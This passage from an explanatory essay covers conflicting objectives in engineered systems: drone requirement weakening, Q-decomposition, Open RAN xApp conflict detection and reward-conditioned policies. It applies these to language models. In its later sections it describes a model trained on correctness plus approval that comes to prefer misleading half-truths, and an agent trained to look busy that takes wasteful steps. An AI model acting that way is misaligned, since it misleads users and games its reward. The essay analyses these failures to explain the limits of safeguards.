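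A designer can weaken the formula by lowering the altitude it requires or shortening the period it covers. If it applied only at second 0, the robustness would be 1. The designer also sets a limit on each change, such as never accepting an altitude below 2 metres.

In the organ-delivery example, lowering the landing threshold from 10% to 5% lets the drone finish the trip despite the turbulence, but raises the risk of running out of power. The drone could instead fly more slowly to save power. The delivery would be later, but the threshold would only need to drop to 8%.

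At run time, a program solves this problem:

minimize Δ₁ + Δ₂, so that both weakened requirements hold during the predicted flight

Each Δ measures how far the program weakens one requirement, expressed as the gain in robustness that results. The prediction comes from a simple model of how the drone's actions change its position, speed and battery level. The program jointly chooses the actions and how far to weaken each requirement.

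Suppose the battery is at 9% and the drone needs another 3% to reach the hospital. It would arrive with 6%, so the smallest sufficient change lowers the threshold from 10% to 6%. If a headwind raises that 3% to 5%, the drone would arrive with 4%, which is below the 5% limit, so the problem has no solution if delivery cannot be delayed. The program then carries out one of the two features' actions.

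Adding the two changes is a problem when they have different units, because there is no natural way to convert a percentage of battery into metres per second of speed. This did not matter in Chu and colleagues' experiments, where they either fixed one requirement or measured both as distances.

#### The drone experiments

They tested the method on four features in a flight simulator, as two conflicting pairs:

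- Delivery against safe landing. The program could lower the battery threshold from 40% to 20%, but could not weaken the delivery requirement.
- Avoiding a pursuing drone against staying inside the map. The program could reduce both safety distances, from 10 to 2 and from 20 to 2.

For each pair, they generated 25 random scenarios and ran each one four times. Two runs used weakening, with a different feature as the fallback each time, and two used a fixed priority, with a different feature favoured each time.

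In both pairs, weakening gave higher average robustness across the two requirements. The averages for the delivery drone were still negative because it cannot both land and fly on. Weakening also did not guarantee that the minimum requirements were met. In the worst case, the drone could no longer avoid the boundary, and the robustness of that requirement fell to −22.26, compared with −46.26 under a fixed priority. Chu and colleagues conclude that a priority is better when one requirement is critical.

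The comparison somewhat favours compromise, because averaging the two requirements penalizes a method that deliberately sacrifices one of them. Solving the problem took 0.28 seconds on average, within the drone's half-second control cycle, but solving it could take too long for more complex systems.

Weakening suits requirements that set an amount. Suppose the account assistant described earlier may make three look-ups before it has to hand the customer to a person, and each look-up succeeds 20% of the time. It will find the record in 49% of cases. Raising the limit to five increases this to 67% but adds some delay. The requirement "Do not mislead the user" has no threshold that a designer could safely relax in the same way.

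### Modules that learn separately

The telephone and drone methods work on features that remain separate. A designer can also keep learned behaviours separate by training one module for each reward. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) introduced Q-decomposition, in which each module estimates how much of its own reward will follow from each possible action. An arbiter adds up these estimates, called Q-values, for each action and selects the action with the highest sum.

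The sum can be misleading if each module's estimate assumes that the module will control all later actions. Suppose a delivery robot has two modules, A and B, each serving a different customer. The robot can go to a depot, which earns each module 6 points, or to a junction. At the junction, turning left earns module A 10 points and turning right earns module B 10 points, but the robot can turn only once.

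| Choice | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Junction, if each module expects to choose the turn | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Junction, if the robot will turn left | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the estimates in the second row, the robot goes to the junction and earns 10 points when it could have earned 12. This happens when each module uses Q-learning, an algorithm that assumes later actions will be the best ones for that module's reward. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from the actions that the whole robot takes next, so it produces the estimates in the third row and the robot chooses correctly. Russell and Zimdars show that Q-decomposition with Sarsa reaches the best policy for the total reward, while separate Q-learning does not.

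In the medicine example, telling the half-truth still earns the highest total reward. However, Q-decomposition lets an engineer see which module favoured an action and change a module's weight after training. *Strategy Masking* (2025) develops a related idea as a guardrail, dividing an agent's reward and its estimates of future reward into dimensions so that developers can adjust its incentives.

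But changing a weight after training can go wrong. Suppose the engineer multiplies the weight on module B by ten. The best plan is now to go to the junction and turn right, which earns 100 points, compared with 66 at the depot. But the stored value of going to the junction is still based on turning left, so it is only 10, and the robot goes to the depot. The modules have to learn again before their estimates fit the new weights.

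The robot's modules also have the same scale problem as the simulated rabbit's. If B's programmer had written rewards ten times as large from the start, the robot would have learned to ignore A. Adding Q-values makes sense when the modules serve one goal and share a scale, but modules with different goals may have no common scale. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents that manage networks in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, a working draft for internet engineers. They warn that the choice of rule for combining the agents' preferences can implicitly settle questions that the operator should decide.

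### Conflicts between programs in mobile networks

Mobile networks provide the closest current parallel to the old telephone problem. An open radio access network, or Open RAN, lets an operator control its base stations with programs, called xApps, from several companies. Fang, Hong and colleagues explain in *ZODIAC* (2026) that companies usually design, train and test xApps in isolation. Many are neural networks, so an engineer cannot find conflicts by reading their rules.

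| Type of conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs send incompatible commands for the same setting | One raises a transmitter's power to improve coverage and another lowers it to save energy |
| Indirect | Programs change different settings that affect the same result | A change in power alters the data speeds that a load-balancing program relies on |
| Implicit | Each program respects a limit alone, but together they break it | Their combined actions exceed a hidden capacity of the network |

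The last definition closely matches the formal test for feature interactions, but not everyone uses it. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls a conflict implicit when a program changes a setting and affects a result that has no known link to that setting. It also criticizes the industry's official definitions as unclear. By the paper's definition, a conflict can stop being implicit once an engineer adds the missing link to a catalogue.

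#### Finding the conflicts

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) divides the methods into those that work before the programs act on the network and those that work while they run. PACIFISTA profiles programs in a test environment and estimates how severely they would conflict. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes how the operator can then block combinations above a chosen severity. GRAPHICA uses a neural network to predict the type of conflict and identify the program that caused it. The most basic run-time method detects a conflict when a performance measure crosses a threshold, which happens only after service has suffered.

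Most methods need data from programs running together, which may not exist before deployment. Fang and colleagues therefore try to predict conflicts from recordings of each program running alone. Their system, ZODIAC, learns models of each program and the network, then searches for conditions, such as user movements, in which the modeled programs would conflict most. It penalizes uncertain predictions because an error in a model can look like a conflict.

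In tests, ZODIAC's ranking of conditions correlated at about 0.48 with their actual severity, compared with at most 0.34 for the other search methods. That is good enough to choose what to test first, but not to rule a combination safe. A reward designer who has already trained one model on each term could try a similar search, but would still need a measure of what counts as a conflict.

#### Deciding whether to intervene

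Some conflicts disappear before anyone has to act. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) built a run-time method that can tolerate a conflict, wait, or intervene, and tested it on the direct conflict over transmitter power. The operator wants the weakest signal to stay at or above −95 dBm (less negative values mean stronger signals).

The method predicts the next signal and adds a margin for error, set at 3.36 dB because about 95% of past errors were no larger. Suppose one program asks for 1 dB more power and the other for 1 dB less, so the predicted signal stays the same:

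| Predicted signal (dBm) | Range with the margin (dBm) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | −93.36 to −86.64 | Tolerate, because even the worst case is acceptable |
| −95 | −98.36 to −91.64 | Wait for another measurement and hold back the power cut |
| −102 | −105.36 to −98.64 | Intervene, because even the best case is too weak |

If the result is still uncertain after two half-second control cycles, the method intervenes anyway. When it intervenes, it allows as much of the power cut as the signal strength permits. At −92.5 dBm, for example, it allows 14% of the cut.

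Wadud and colleagues simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices under 20 sets of random conditions:

| Method | Data speed (Mbit/s) | Energy (J) | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage program always wins | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, wait or intervene | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Resolving the conflicts clearly helped in this simulation, but the signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions. In 30 of the interventions, removing every requested power cut would still have left the signal too weak.

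The advantage over a fixed priority is harder to explain, because the priority rule always blocked the energy-saving program's cuts and so should have protected the signal at least as well. Wadud and colleagues credit the way their method manages each intervention, but they do not show how this produced a stronger signal.

They also report 30% fewer interventions, based on one run in which the method intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts. It delayed requests in another 101, so only 19 conflicts went through unchanged. The 30% figure therefore depends on not counting delays as interventions.

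### What run-time action cannot repair

All these methods need separate actions to choose between or adjust. When two xApps each send a request, for example, a manager can block one. But a language model trained on the sum of correctness and approval produces one reply in which the two terms are already combined, so a manager cannot select a part that comes from the correctness term alone.

The manager can sample several replies and reject the half-truths, but this works only if the model still produces acceptable replies often enough. In the earlier calculation, training on the equal sum could raise the half-truth to about 5% or about 96% of replies, depending on the KL penalty. At 5%, two attempts almost always include an acceptable reply. At 96%, eight attempts include one only about 28% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 74 attempts. The manager also needs a reliable test for half-truths,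 because ranking the replies by the composite reward would select the half-truth whenever one appeared.

A filter can also block a bad reply and send the safe default instead. This protects the user in that conversation, but the model's disposition stays the same and can show up in forms the filter does not recognize. An instruction not to mention goblins also leaves the disposition unchanged. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the earlier model and could restore it instead of repairing the new one.

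The distinction matters most for agents that take many steps. A manager can stop an agent from deleting a file, but an agent trained to look busy may choose slightly wasteful steps throughout a task. Each step might be acceptable alone, so the manager would have no clear conflict to resolve.

### Policies that take the reward as an input

A designer can keep some of this choice open by training a policy that receives the reward's weights as an input. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) tests this with simulated robots. The robot collects all its experience while pursuing its usual reward, but the training program stores the score on each term separately. About half of the training updates use the usual weights. For the rest, in one version of the method, the program multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4, recalculates the reward,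 and gives the policy the new weights.

After training, an operator can change the weights and get different behaviour without retraining. The researchers tested this on three tasks by asking for different running speeds, standing heights and movement penalties. Average performance on these alternative goals was 0.26 for ordinary policies and 0.58 for reward-conditioned ones. The reward-conditioned policies also did about 10% better across 23 of their usual tasks.

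This avoids the outdated estimates in the junction example, because the policy learns values for many sets of weights. It also lets a run-time manager control the policy by changing the weights. In the medicine example, the manager could raise the weight on correctness from 0.5 to 0.7 for questions that users cannot check, and a policy that had learned the values well would switch from the half-truth to the complete answer.

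But the policy may not have learned it well. Nauman and colleagues found that their policy responded less reliably as the requested goal moved further from the usual one, since it had little relevant experience. A model that gives the half-truth in 96% of its replies under the usual weights would have few complete answers to learn from. Exploring under other weights during training would provide more of them, but in their experiments this reduced performance on the usual task.

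The advice to remove conflicts between gradients may not always hold. On eight tasks, the alternative rewards that helped the usual task most tended to be those whose gradients conflicted with it more often (correlation 0.51). The researchers gave the policy information about which reward applied, and performance fell significantly when they withheld it. Conflicting terms may therefore do less harm when a model can learn a separate response to each combination than when it must learn one response to their sum.

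The method has not been tested here on language models, and the goblin case is a reason for caution. OpenAI's model also had an input indicating when the Nerdy reward applied, yet the goblin habit spread to other conversations. Changing the weights also cannot add a missing term, so no setting would make the policy account for whether it misleads the user.
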